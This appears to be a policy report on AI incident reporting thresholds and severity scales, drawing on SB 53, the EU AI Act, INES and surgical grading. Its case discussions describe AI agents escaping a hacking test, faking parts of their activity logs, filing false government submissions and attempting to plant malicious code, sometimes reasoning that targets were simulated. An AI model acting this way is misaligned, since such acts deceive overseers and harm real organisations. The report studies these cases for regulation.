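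At a hearing in the California legislature on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The San Francisco news site Mission Local quotes a spokesperson for the office as saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

The three categories that require harm clearly don't apply. That leaves the deception category, which applies only if all its conditions are met. Arnold and Llerena considered each condition in July, and the table adds what outside investigators later found.

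| Condition | Reasons to think the breach met it | Reasons to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive techniques against the developer | The agents got round their restrictions and tried to pass the test with stolen answers. Investigators later found that they had faked parts of their activity logs. | The agents may simply have used every available means to finish the task. |
| Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour | The test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. | The agents were in a hacking test at the time. |
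| Materially higher risk of catastrophe | Agents that can hack on their own could do more damage in future. | The breach was a long way from mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. |

Arnold and Llerena wrote that it was unclear from public reports whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The research groups METR and Redwood Research described the faked logs in late August, after the official had told the legislature that the breach fell below the threshold. The new evidence strengthened the case on deception but did little to settle the condition on catastrophic risk. Two careful lawyers who read the law the same way could have reached different answers in July and August because they had different facts. Arnold and Llerena object in particular that a report is supposed to produce the facts, but under SB 53 a company needs many of them before it can tell whether it has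 to report.

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the breach, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

The breach caused no death, injury or disruption of critical infrastructure, and it arguably did no serious damage to property. Fischer and Presta point out that Commission guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines aren't binding.

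The other concerns timing, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads this exemption as covering the test and argues that the reporting duty is also tied to market access. OpenAI has said it never released the model mainly responsible, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how the rule applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

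The Commission has not settled the question. In October it asked OpenAI for more information about the breach, and asked Anthropic about a similar episode in which its model attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. As of 6 December the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

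California and OpenAI were applying different definitions, so they did not disagree in the way two surgeons disagree about a grade. OpenAI may also have notified the AI Office as a precaution. Its other decisions suggest that the European threshold is hard to apply. OpenAI filed a report about the agents that took over the German wiki, but it filed no formal report about another security incident, known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, which adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be.

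### A stress test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues tested whether criteria like these catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They designed their own framework, drawing on AI laws and on rules from health, finance and other fields, and applied it to ten documented incidents. An assessor works through eight criteria:

1. whether AI was a cause of the incident
2. whether the incident is in scope, since some laws exclude military uses
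3. whether it needs immediate escalation, because a model helped with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, somebody stole a model's weights, or the developer lost control
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case the assessor grades them together
5. what kind of harm occurred, and whether it reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level severity scale
6. whether it is spreading across borders
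7. whether it caused irreversible harm with effects in other countries
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness in other systems

There are three possible outcomes, which depend on the need for an international response as well as on severity.

| Outcome | What it calls for | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | International coordination | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; Russian influence campaigns; disinformation planted in AI training data |
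| Alert | Sharing information or offering support | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly targeted a software maintainer |
| Discard | No international response | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

An incident marked "Discard" can still be severe. The framework discarded the school shooting because AI might have detected the danger but did not cause it, and the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

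The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI's role was easy to identify. Gomez and colleagues used the harder cases to identify four design patterns that make reporting systems miss incidents.

If a developer must report only once harm occurs, it may not know that it has a duty to report. For example, it may see its model help somebody with a biological weapon but never learn what that person did next. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues would allow such triggers for AI when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the harm.

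A law that applies its threshold to each incident separately can fail to cover harm that accumulates across incidents, as with the huge number of sexualised images that people made with Grok.

The EU's item on fundamental rights is hard to test because a company first has to list every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one and work out how an infringement would appear in its data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to test but leave out incidents of moderate severity. Gomez and colleagues prefer DORA's approach, which lies between the two.

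A reporting rule built around incidents does not suit a continuing condition. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. This pattern has no start or end date, so the rule would be triggered permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which track fraud against a normal level and act when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, the trigger would be an unusual rise in the rate or severity of harm. Developers would first have to agree on what to count, because OpenAI and Anthropic currently measure different things.

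Only the pattern about untestable thresholds is mainly a reliability problem. The others would remain even if every grader agreed, because the graders would all miss the same incidents.

Gomez and colleagues did not test whether different assessors would reach the same results, and they acknowledge that assessors might not. At least two of the results seem to depend on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the scale has no rule for combining scores. The researchers still escalated both because they judged each pattern as a whole to be severe. An assessor who followed the numbers strictly would have had no grounds to do so. The coding agent's result is also debatable. The case received only an alert, although the researchers list it under loss of control,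 and loss of control by the developer calls for immediate escalation.

The study covers the law as it stood in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach. That breach would probably have met the framework's third criterion for escalation, which does not require evidence of harm.

### A narrow threshold or a wide one

A narrow threshold has the advantage of clarity. Two officials with the same casualty list will agree on whether it has more than 50 names. Clarity matters when a missed report can cost a company $1 million, because it is unfair to punish a company for misreading a boundary that experts dispute.

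A threshold of seriousness also keeps the number of reports manageable. Dempsey, in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*, cites an account of tens of thousands of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved in ways similar to the Hugging Face breach. An office that could read 100 reports a day would need 200 working days to read 20,000, and a grave case could wait for months behind trivial ones.

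A clear threshold is less useful if no incident passes it. Fischer and Presta write that no escape by an AI agent has clearly met the American states' definition. Two officials who classified every escape so far as "not reportable" would agree completely, but their agreement wouldn't show whether they could recognise a reportable incident.

Arnold and Llerena make a more practical objection, that companies will tell the government little it doesn't already know if they report only mass deaths and enormous damage. A lower threshold would produce information while there is still time to prevent harm, and would matter most for events inside companies, which outsiders can't see. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends that laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. Without a clear duty to report,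 companies decide when to disclose incidents. OpenAI, for example, waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached a Medicare statistics website, according to Fischer and Presta.

The burden of reporting depends on both the number of reports and what each must contain. The American state laws require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena therefore suggest a low threshold for brief reports and a high one for more demanding disclosures. GovAI's proposal similarly reserves independent investigations for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Either proposal would replace the two-level scale with one of at least three levels, and a company unsure whether an incident crossed the upper threshold would still have to send a brief report.

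The lower boundary would need to be defined as carefully as the upper one. The federal guidance drops the requirement for harm but applies only to "significant" uninstructed actions, and graders could disagree about that word as easily as about "serious". For example, one grader might call the 20 false visa applications filed with a government department significant, while another might dismiss them because they were incomplete and the department processed none of them.

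## Choosing what an AI severity grade should measure

In October 2026, Anthropic and the White House described the same events very differently. During tests, an Anthropic model had filed 20 false visa applications on a live government website, and Philadelphia police had received a homicide tip from another false submission. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes these and similar cases as having "minimal real-world impact". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" and told all AI companies to disclose such incidents immediately.

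Anthropic described the damage, while the task force was more concerned with what the models had done and whose systems they had used. Anyone designing a severity scale has to decide whether to measure one of these or record both. The three main things a grade could measure are the size of the harm, the response the event required, and the danger it revealed.

### The size of the harm

The most obvious things to grade are deaths, money lost and the number of people affected. Readers can understand such a grade without a manual and use it to compare very different systems, since a death counts the same whether a vehicle or a medical chatbot led to it.

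Exact figures are rarely available soon after an event, so graders need bands. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) builds on a method that engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft to estimate how likely each bad outcome is and how severe it would be. A severity grade needs only the severity estimate. Where past data are scarce, the paper recommends coarse bands, such as orders of magnitude, over precise figures. If one newspaper puts a loss at $200,000 and another at $700,000, graders using either figure would choose the same band, $100,000 to $1 million.

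If each of the framework's six harm levels covered a factor of ten, they would range from a single death to just under a million. That range suits the framework's purpose, which is to assess in advance whether an AI system could cause a catastrophe. It is much less useful for grading past incidents, because most of them would fall below the bottom level. Only eight of the 100 incidents in CSET's first taxonomy involved a death. A database would need several more levels for the other 92, defined by harms such as injuries or financial losses.

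The scale also needs to distinguish among the most severe events. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of 174 nuclear accidents since 1946, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the total. If harm from AI turns out to be as uneven, a scale whose top grade starts at 50 deaths would give the same grade to an event with 60 deaths and one with 60,000.

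Deaths and money are each easy to count, but a scale that uses both needs a dollar value for a death. Wheatley and colleagues added up property damage, emergency response, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines, and court and insurance claims, plus $6 million for each death. They took that figure from the low end of the values American agencies use and described the practice as "imperfect and full of controversies". California's SB 53 sets the thresholds for a catastrophe at 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which implies a value of about $20 million per person. A $500 million loss is as bad as about 83 deaths at $6 million each, but only 25 at $20 million each.

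Including fines and court claims creates a further problem, since the same accident will seem more severe in a country whose courts award more.

To apply this anchor, a grader needs to know who was harmed, how badly, and whether the AI system led to the harm. News reports often omit these facts, and some emerge only months later. Even a finding of no harm can be provisional. AISI's technical report says that no real-world harm resulted from its July test "to the best of our knowledge" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

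The main weakness of grading by actual harm is that any event that harmed nobody gets the lowest grade, however close it came to causing harm. This is correct for a record of injuries and losses, but it discards much of the evidence that would be useful to a regulator trying to prevent the next accident.

### The response the event required

Surgeons grade a complication mainly by its treatment because hospitals record treatment and surgeons cannot easily play it down. The nearest equivalent for AI is a ladder of what people did about the event:

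1. the user corrects the error
2. the provider patches the system
3. the provider suspends a feature
4. the provider withdraws the model
5. outside authorities or emergency services step in

This anchor works best for a fault in a product that one company runs and monitors. The company's actions have dates and often become public, and a grader can classify them without estimating any damage. For example, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations after the visa case and others like it. That counts as suspending a feature, which is step 3, regardless of any harm the visa applications caused.

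The surgical rule only partly applies to AI, because a hospital sees and treats the patient and records what it did, while an AI provider may not see the harm at all. The false homicide tip reached Philadelphia police in July, but Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the department in early October, according to Hoefer. For about two months, there was no response to grade. The first of the visa applications dates from May, so that gap was longer.

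A provider may also know about the harm and choose not to respond. In surgery, neglect tends to raise the grade, because a patient with untreated internal bleeding may die, and death is grade V. But if a provider ignores complaints about a chatbot, the people who complained may give up, and the provider would have lowered its own grade by responding less.

Responses also vary for reasons unrelated to severity. A software patch takes little effort and can reach every user at once, so a company might fix a spelling mistake and a dangerous piece of medical advice in the same way and equally quickly. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded, so even the worst failure of an open-weight model might never get past step 2.

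The last step is ambiguous too. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved in its cases. If telling an authority counts as the authority stepping in, the most open companies will get the highest severity grades. If it doesn't, a grader has to decide whether the authority did enough to count as stepping in.

A response-based grade would be more defensible if it used the response a written standard calls for, rather than the provider's actual response. An incident would then keep its higher grade even if the provider did too little. Graders would record the actual response separately, so anyone could see how far it fell short. Someone other than the provider would need to write the standard, and its triggers would have to be facts an outsider can check, such as "the system sent a false report to an emergency service", rather than judgements such as "the system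 behaved dangerously".

The American federal guidance on control incidents offers a partial basis for grading severity. After such an incident, Hoefer writes, developers should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, look for the root cause, and strengthen their controls before the system resumes work. But a standard that calls for the same steps after every incident cannot distinguish a mild one from a grave one.

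A scale based on such guidance would have to specify which incidents call for suspending a feature and which call for withdrawing a model. Writing those rules would require an existing way to judge which incidents are worse. Surgeons had less trouble because their training had taught them which complications need a drain and which need an operation long before anyone turned those treatments into grades. AI companies have no such shared practice, so for now a response-based grade would mostly measure harm or danger indirectly.

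One part of the surgical rule does carry over. When an AI system harms somebody, the help that person needed is a good basis for grading the harm. A hospital admission or a court order leaves a record that the AI provider doesn't control, so it can serve as evidence of how bad the harm was, unlike the provider's own response.

### The danger the event revealed

Nuclear regulators grade danger as well as harm. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) created the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, known as INES, in 1990. It runs from 1, an anomaly, to 7, a major accident. Graders consider three kinds of consequence:

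- harm to people and the environment
- failures of the barriers that contain radiation inside a facility
- weakening of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards that should stop a fault from becoming an accident

The event gets the highest level it reaches on any of the three criteria, but weakened safeguards alone cannot raise it above level 3. A 1989 fire at the Vandellòs power station in Spain disabled several safety systems but released no radiation, and it was rated level 3.

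For weakened safeguards, graders assign a higher level if the consequences could have been worse had every safeguard failed, and a lower level if more safeguards were still working. Two failed pumps can therefore be minor in a plant with four spare ones and a serious incident in a plant with none.

This anchor is most useful when nobody has been hurt yet. A regulator can grade the event without waiting to see who recovers, and can act on the grade before the same weakness kills someone. The American guidance has a category for such events, the "control near-miss", which Hoefer describes as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

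To count the safeguards that remained after a failure, graders need to know which were in place, which failed and what would have happened next. Engineers at a nuclear plant have listed its safeguards in advance. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineers can break a power system into parts and combine the parts' known failure rates, but cannot easily do this with a modern AI model. An AI system may also fail in a way nobody had listed. The count is therefore less certain for AI, and usually only the developer has the logs to attempt it.

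The other difficulty is that graders are judging an outcome that did not happen. The coders on Jiao's team agreed less about plausible worst cases than about the other judgements the team tested.

Grading danger has not made INES precise, either. Wheatley and colleagues compared its levels with the cost of each accident and, where they could, with the radiation released. They found INES scores for only 72 of their 174 accidents. In Western Europe 74% of accidents had scores, compared with 20% in North America, so statistics based on the scores would overrepresent some regions.

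The designers of INES intended each level to be roughly ten times as severe as the one below, but in the data, damage rose by a factor of only about 2.7 per level. Level 3 and level 4 accidents did not differ detectably in cost. Fukushima, a level 7 accident, cost more than $150 billion, while the trend across the other accidents would put a level 7 at about $4.5 billion. Fukushima would have needed a level of 10.6 to fit that trend.

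The radiation figures also had problems. The levels for several large releases were too low, and some level 3 events belonged at level 2. After 1980, scores fell more than damage did, which Wheatley and colleagues think may mean that graders have underestimated severity since then.

Part of this criticism is unfair, because Wheatley and colleagues acknowledge that INES levels were never meant to track money. A release in an empty region costs less than the same release near a city. Their dataset also left out events with no deaths and less than $50,000 in damage, which removed the least costly near misses from the lower levels.

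But the design of the scale probably contributes to the muddle. A level 3 may be a fire that released nothing or an accident that exposed a worker to radiation, and readers can't tell which from the number alone. Repairs can cost as much after the fire as after a small release. INES grades weakened safeguards only up to level 3, so this mixture probably blurs the figures most at levels 3 and 4. Researchers who want to know whether accidents are becoming more harmful or safeguards weaker have to go back to the individual reports.

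Wheatley and colleagues prefer a continuous measure, the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale, which other researchers had proposed:

magnitude = log₁₀(20 × R)

R is the radiation released, in terabecquerels. A release of 50 terabecquerels has a magnitude of 3, and one ten times larger has a magnitude of 4. The scale has no top grade, and once graders know R, they have nothing to interpret. Wheatley's team compare this with seismology, where a scale based on the energy an earthquake releases (Richter) gradually replaced one based on what people felt and which buildings fell (Mercalli).

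AI incidents have no common physical quantity to measure, like energy or radiation, so an AI scale will have to describe its levels in words, as Mercalli's did, and graders will have to interpret them. Unlike INES, the magnitude scale also cannot grade events that released no radiation, such as the fire at Vandellòs.

### An illustrative scale

The most useful lesson from INES is to grade danger separately from harm. People who describe AI incidents already tend to judge the two separately. Anthropic calls the impact of its cases minimal, and also considers them "significantly less severe from an alignment and security perspective" than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. AISI (2026) writes that its July test caused no real-world harm but was "still a serious incident".

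The scale below is only an illustration, and nobody has tested it. Each event gets a number for the harm that happened and a letter for the danger it revealed.

| Harm grade | What happened to people | Or total financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harm, apart from time spent looking into the event | None |
| 1 | The people affected put things right themselves | Under $1,000 |
| 2 | Putting things right took a professional, a court or a public body, with no lasting harm | $1,000 to $1 million |
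| 3 | Somebody needed hospital treatment, lost their liberty or suffered lasting harm | Over $1 million |
| 4 | One to nine people died | |
| 5 | Ten or more people died | |

| Danger mark | Harm that would plausibly have followed if the last thing that stopped the event had failed |
|---|---|
| A | Grade 0 or 1 |
| B | Grade 2 |
| C | Grade 3, 4 or 5 |

The harm grade is the highest row that applies. As in surgery, grades 1 to 3 depend on what help the harmed person needed, regardless of what the provider did. Financial loss alone never raises an event above grade 3, which avoids putting a price on a death. The drawback is that the collapse of a bank would get the same grade as a $2 million fraud. Graders should therefore write the number of deaths and the size of the loss next to the grade, so that readers can tell 60 deaths from 60,000 without relying on the grade.

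To set the danger mark for an error that a guard caught, the grader supposes only that the guard missed it and works out what would plausibly have followed. If nothing stopped the event, the mark follows from the harm grade. This is cruder than the INES method, which counts every remaining safeguard, but it keeps the idea that an event one step from disaster is worse than one three steps away. Allowing only one change also limits how far graders can speculate. Otherwise, they could imagine a path from almost any software fault to a catastrophe.

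A question mark after the grade means nobody has established whether the AI system led to the harm. A grader who can't tell what happened should write "unknown" instead of guessing 0, because a 0 means somebody checked.

### Four cases under each anchor

Suppose a lawyer in a civil dispute over $20,000 files a document citing several court decisions that a chatbot invented. The other side's lawyers waste a few thousand dollars' worth of time looking for them. The judge notices the fake decisions before ruling and orders the lawyer to pay for that time, and the lawyer files a corrected version.

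Suppose also that someone dies by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. The family holds the company responsible, but the company disputes this and has changed nothing. No court has ruled on the case.

The other two cases are real. The first is the 20 visa applications, one from May 2026 and 19 from August, and the second is the attempt to plant malicious code during AISI's July test. The State Department processed none of the applications, and an official told Curi and colleagues that the model had not compromised or hacked any of its systems. AISI briefed Britain's national cyber security centre after ending its tests, according to Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons.

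The table gives the response anchor two columns, since its result depends on whether courts, authorities and emergency services count.

| Case | Size of harm | Response, leaving out outside bodies | Response, counting outside bodies | Danger revealed | Illustrative scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 2: a few thousand dollars | 1: the lawyer corrects the filing | 5: a court steps in | B: a wrong ruling over $20,000 | 2B |
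| Death linked to a chatbot | 4: one death | 0: the company changes nothing | 5: emergency services attend | C: one death | 4C? |
| Visa applications | 0: none | 3: Anthropic cuts live web access | 5: Anthropic tells the White House and the agencies | A: wasted staff time | 0A |
| AISI's test | 0: none | 3: AISI ends the tests | 5: AISI briefs the cyber security centre | C: malicious code reaches the project's users | 0C |

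The response anchor does worst. If outside bodies' responses don't count, it puts the death at the bottom, because the company did nothing, and both tests at the top, because Anthropic and AISI reacted firmly. If those responses do count, all four cases get the highest grade, so the scale doesn't distinguish between them.

Grading by harm ranks the death sensibly but puts the invented citations above the attempt to plant malicious code. It also gives the two tests the same grade, although Anthropic and AISI describe them very differently. Arghire (2026), in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, reports that Anthropic described its model's behaviour in AISI's test as severe.

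Grading by danger gives the tests different grades, but it gives AISI's test the same grade as the death. INES avoids such ties by capping the grade of events that only weakened safeguards. The illustrative scale avoids them by keeping the number, which distinguishes 0C from 4C even though they share a letter.

A scale that gives two results does not produce a single ranking, but different users need different rankings. Somebody compensating victims can sort by the number, and an investigator looking for weaknesses can sort by the letter. A law could require a report for any event with a grade of 3 or above or a mark of C. Provided that a disputed cause did not excuse the company from reporting, the law would cover the chatbot death and AISI's test. It would leave out the visa applications and the invented citations.

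Graders could reasonably disagree about some of these results. AISI's test gets a C only if the malicious code would have caused lasting harm or losses above $1 million, which depends on what the code did and how many people use the project. If the project has a few dozen users, a B might be fairer. The citations would deserve a C if the case were a criminal appeal, since a wrong ruling could keep somebody in prison.

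The visa applications are harder to grade. They were incomplete, so processing them would probably only have wasted some of the department's time. But the homicide tip seems to have come from a similar failure, in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. If the police had acted on it, an innocent person could have been questioned or arrested. The tip would get a B or a C, while the applications got an A. Because the mark covers a single event, it can understate how dangerous a kind of behaviour is when the model happens to pick a harmless target.

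The task force could therefore accept the grade of 0A for the visa applications and still want to know about them. It was concerned that a model had made false submissions to government systems, and whether that should be reportable depends on control as well as severity. A second letter would record the loss of control, but graders may disagree about each additional mark.

### Why failures found in tests need the danger mark

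People who test AI models try to set up their tests so that failures harm nobody. When they succeed, every failure they find has a harm grade of 0. A scale that measured only harm would therefore measure how well the testers contained the model rather than how the model behaved.

A harm grade alone could not compare models either. In AISI's test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. All 19 would get a harm grade of 0. A fair comparison would need both the danger mark and the number of runs each model had.

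One objection is that a model may behave badly in a test because it has worked out that it is in one. If a model attacks only people it believes are imaginary, its behaviour might reveal little about what it would do to real ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by rerunning AISI's test in simulated versions of the original setting. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation, as it had in July, but the grounds it gave were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

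In July the targets were real, so the model's belief that they were simulated did not protect them. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Graders should therefore not lower the letter for the danger mark because the model seemed to think it was in a test.

Tests with entirely simulated targets need one more rule. If the software project and its maintainer had both been fakes on a sealed machine, no safeguard failure could have harmed anyone. The mark as defined would then be an A, which poorly describes a model that attempted a serious attack. Graders should instead grade the attack as if the simulated people and systems were real, and record that they were simulated. The same attack would then get a C in both settings, and readers could still tell which one had put real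 people at risk.

A grade from a test can also overstate the danger in ordinary use. AISI switches off some safety filters to find out what models can do, but customers use the same models with those filters on. The grader cannot assume the filters would have worked, but should list the protections the testers removed, so that readers don't mistake a C from a test with no filters for a C from a product with all of them.

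Over time, such records could show how well the danger mark predicts harm. Hoefer suggests that a large enough collection of reports would reveal which events look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm. If behaviour marked C in tests later appeared in incidents with high harm grades, regulators would have good reason to act on the mark. If it seldom did, the definition of C would need tightening. This check would be impossible with a database that recorded only harm, because every failure in a test would have the same grade.

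A developer that runs 10,000 tests can find more failures than one that runs 100, even if its models are safer. Publishing the number of danger marks without the number of tests would penalise the developer that tested more and encourage others to test less.

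## Deciding what counts as one incident and adding up several

A database can record a dozen fatal car crashes as twelve incidents or as one. The AIID has separate entries for many crashes involving the same car models, but it also has a single entry, number 711, for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents. On the illustrative 0 to 5 scale of harm, a crash that kills one person is a 4 and an incident that kills ten or more is a 5. If twelve crashes each kill one person, two graders could agree about every death and still differ, with one recording twelve 4s and the other a single 5.

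Financial losses add up in the same way. Suppose a faulty billing system overcharges 600 customers by $2,000 each. Each loss is a grade 2, but the total of $1.2 million is a grade 3. If a law required reports from grade 3 upwards, a company could avoid reporting by treating each customer as a separate incident. Graders therefore need to agree on what counts as one incident before they can agree on a grade.

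### Incidents without clear edges

The AIID's editors have trouble with events that have no clear start or end, events that repeat, and harm that spreads over a whole population. Paeth and colleagues illustrate this with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of tax fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The accusations left families with severe financial burdens, many children went into foster care, and the government resigned.

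It is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use. It is just as hard to say when the harm ended, because debts and broken families outlast a false accusation. The editors also had to choose between one record for the whole scandal and one for each family, and they chose a single record, incident 101.

On the illustrative scale, that record would be a single grade 3, the same grade as one person's stay in hospital. Separate records would produce a long list of 2s and 3s, with a 3 for each family that suffered lasting harm. A chart of serious incidents would rise by one with the single record, or by the number of those families with separate records, and it would be uncertain which year the rise belonged in.

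Incident dates are often unclear. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. The researchers could date 1,036 of the incidents by when the harm began, but had to use the date in the database for the other 865.

Influence campaigns can run for years and change as they go. The AIID has an entry for one deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and others for long-running Russian disinformation campaigns. A single fake could easily appear both in its own record and in a campaign's record, so anyone adding up the records would count it twice.

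Repeated events are a problem because there can be so many of them. A translation tool can make the same offensive mistake for many people, and a chatbot with millions of users can mislead thousands of them even if it seldom invents facts. News reports often lack the technical details needed to tell whether two such failures had the same cause.

Harm to a society may not be visible in any one person. In one AIID incident, YouTube's algorithm allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to the users who already doubted the election most, but none of them suffered an obvious injury. The editors index such incidents anyway, though Paeth and colleagues say these cases are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare. The incident would be hard to grade properly on the illustrative scale, which has no row for damage to an election. Companies rarely warn investors about such harm. Allmendinger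 and colleagues found that company filings covered the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to social systems such as democracy or the supply of news.

### Variants and written merge rules

McGregor and colleagues proposed calling a repeated incident a "variant" if it has the same causes, similar harms and the same AI systems as one already in the database. If a facial recognition system at a checkpoint keeps misidentifying people, the first known case is the incident and every later one is a variant of it. Editors fully describe and classify only the first case, since a small team could not do this thousands of times.

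Each variant gets its own number, so an editor can group events without losing any of them. AIID:101.3, for example, would be the third variant of incident 101, and the prefix shows which database assigned the number.

Variants have similar harms, but the severity can differ. One misidentification may delay a traveller for ten minutes, while another leads to an arrest. If editors copied the first case's grade to all its variants, the arrest would get the same grade as the delay. Each variant therefore needs its own grade, even if its other labels come from the original incident.

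Allmendinger and colleagues wrote more detailed rules because they had to combine records from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor. They count one harmful event, or one continuous episode, as one incident. The table paraphrases their rules for what to join and what to keep separate.

| Join | Keep apart |
|---|---|
| Reports of the same event | Separate events of the same kind |
| Reports of one continuous episode, by the same system and the same organisation | The same harm by different organisations |
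| Later investigations, lawsuits, fines and recalls | Trend stories, round-ups and pages about a system |

Software first proposed groups of records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other. A language model then divided each group into incidents. Human editors had already separated the incidents in the AIID and AIAAIC, so the researchers were more careful about merging those records. The model compared possible duplicates from these databases in pairs. If it classified two records as the same incident, it repeated the check twice without access to its first answer, and the majority answer stood. This process left 9,001 incidents.

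The model's instructions are to keep records separate when it is unsure, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". That is sensible for a study of which kinds of incident companies disclose. A later editor can find and remove a duplicate, but may never notice that an incident is missing.

Missing a merge distorts severity grades more than merging wrongly, because it can count the same death twice or split a large loss into several small ones that each stay below a threshold. Keeping uncertain cases separate is still the better default, because a missed merge is easier to correct. Variant numbers would make the choice less important, since editors could separate events they had grouped wrongly.

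Under these rules, the Dutch scandal would count as one incident because it was a continuous episode involving one system and one government. The Autopilot crashes would count as separate events of the same kind, but the rules don't settle where the investigation belongs, since it responds to all the crashes at once. Graders could also disagree about what counts as continuous. Anthropic's model filed one false visa application in May and 19 in August, which they could reasonably call one episode or two.

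The 45-day window causes problems when coverage of an incident stretches over a long period. If the OECD's monitor picks up a court ruling two years after the harm, the software may not group it with the original event unless the two records share an article.

### How surgeons add up complications

A surgical patient can have an infection, a second operation and kidney failure within a week. Studies that use the Clavien-Dindo scale usually report only the worst of these, so a patient with one grade IIIb complication looks the same as a patient with a IIIb and five others. *The comprehensive complication index* (Slankamenac, Graf and colleagues, 2013) introduced the CCI, which combines all of a patient's complications into one score from 0 to 100.

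The method for calculating each grade's weight comes from marketing research. Patients and physicians rated the severity of 30 complications from 0 to 100, and a grade's weight is the patients' median rating multiplied by the physicians' median rating. For example, median ratings of 35 and 50 would give 1,750, the weight for grade II. *Postoperative complications in gastrointestinal surgery* (De la Plaza Llamas and Ramia, 2019) gives the number of raters as 227 patients and 245 physicians, the same numbers as in the 2011 survey by Slankamenac and colleagues.

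To calculate a patient's score, surgeons add up the weights of all the complications, take the square root and halve it:

CCI = √(sum of the weights) / 2

A patient who dies scores 100 regardless of other complications. The weights and scores below come from the trial protocol *The effect of perioperative of dexamethasone on postoperative complications after pancreaticoduodenectomy (PANDEX)*, and the median ratings come from the 2011 survey.

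| Grade | Median rating, 2011 | Weight | CCI for one complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 | 300 | 8.7 |
| II | 40 | 1,750 | 20.9 |
| IIIa | 50 | 2,750 | 26.2 |
| IIIb | 70 | 4,550 | 33.7 |
| IVa | 85 | 7,200 | 42.4 |
| IVb | 95 | 8,550 | 46.2 |
| V (death) | not rated | none | 100 |

A single complication scores about half its median rating. Its weight is the product of two ratings, so the square root of the weight is close to a typical rating, which the formula then halves. Halving leaves room at the top of the scale for patients with several complications.

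| Complications | Sum of weights | CCI |
|---|---|---|
| One grade II | 1,750 | 20.9 |
| One grade II and one grade IIIb | 6,300 | 39.7 |
| Four grade IIs | 7,000 | 41.8 |
| One grade IVa | 7,200 | 42.4 |

By this measure, four complications that each needed drugs or a transfusion are almost as bad as one failed organ in intensive care.

### What the square root does

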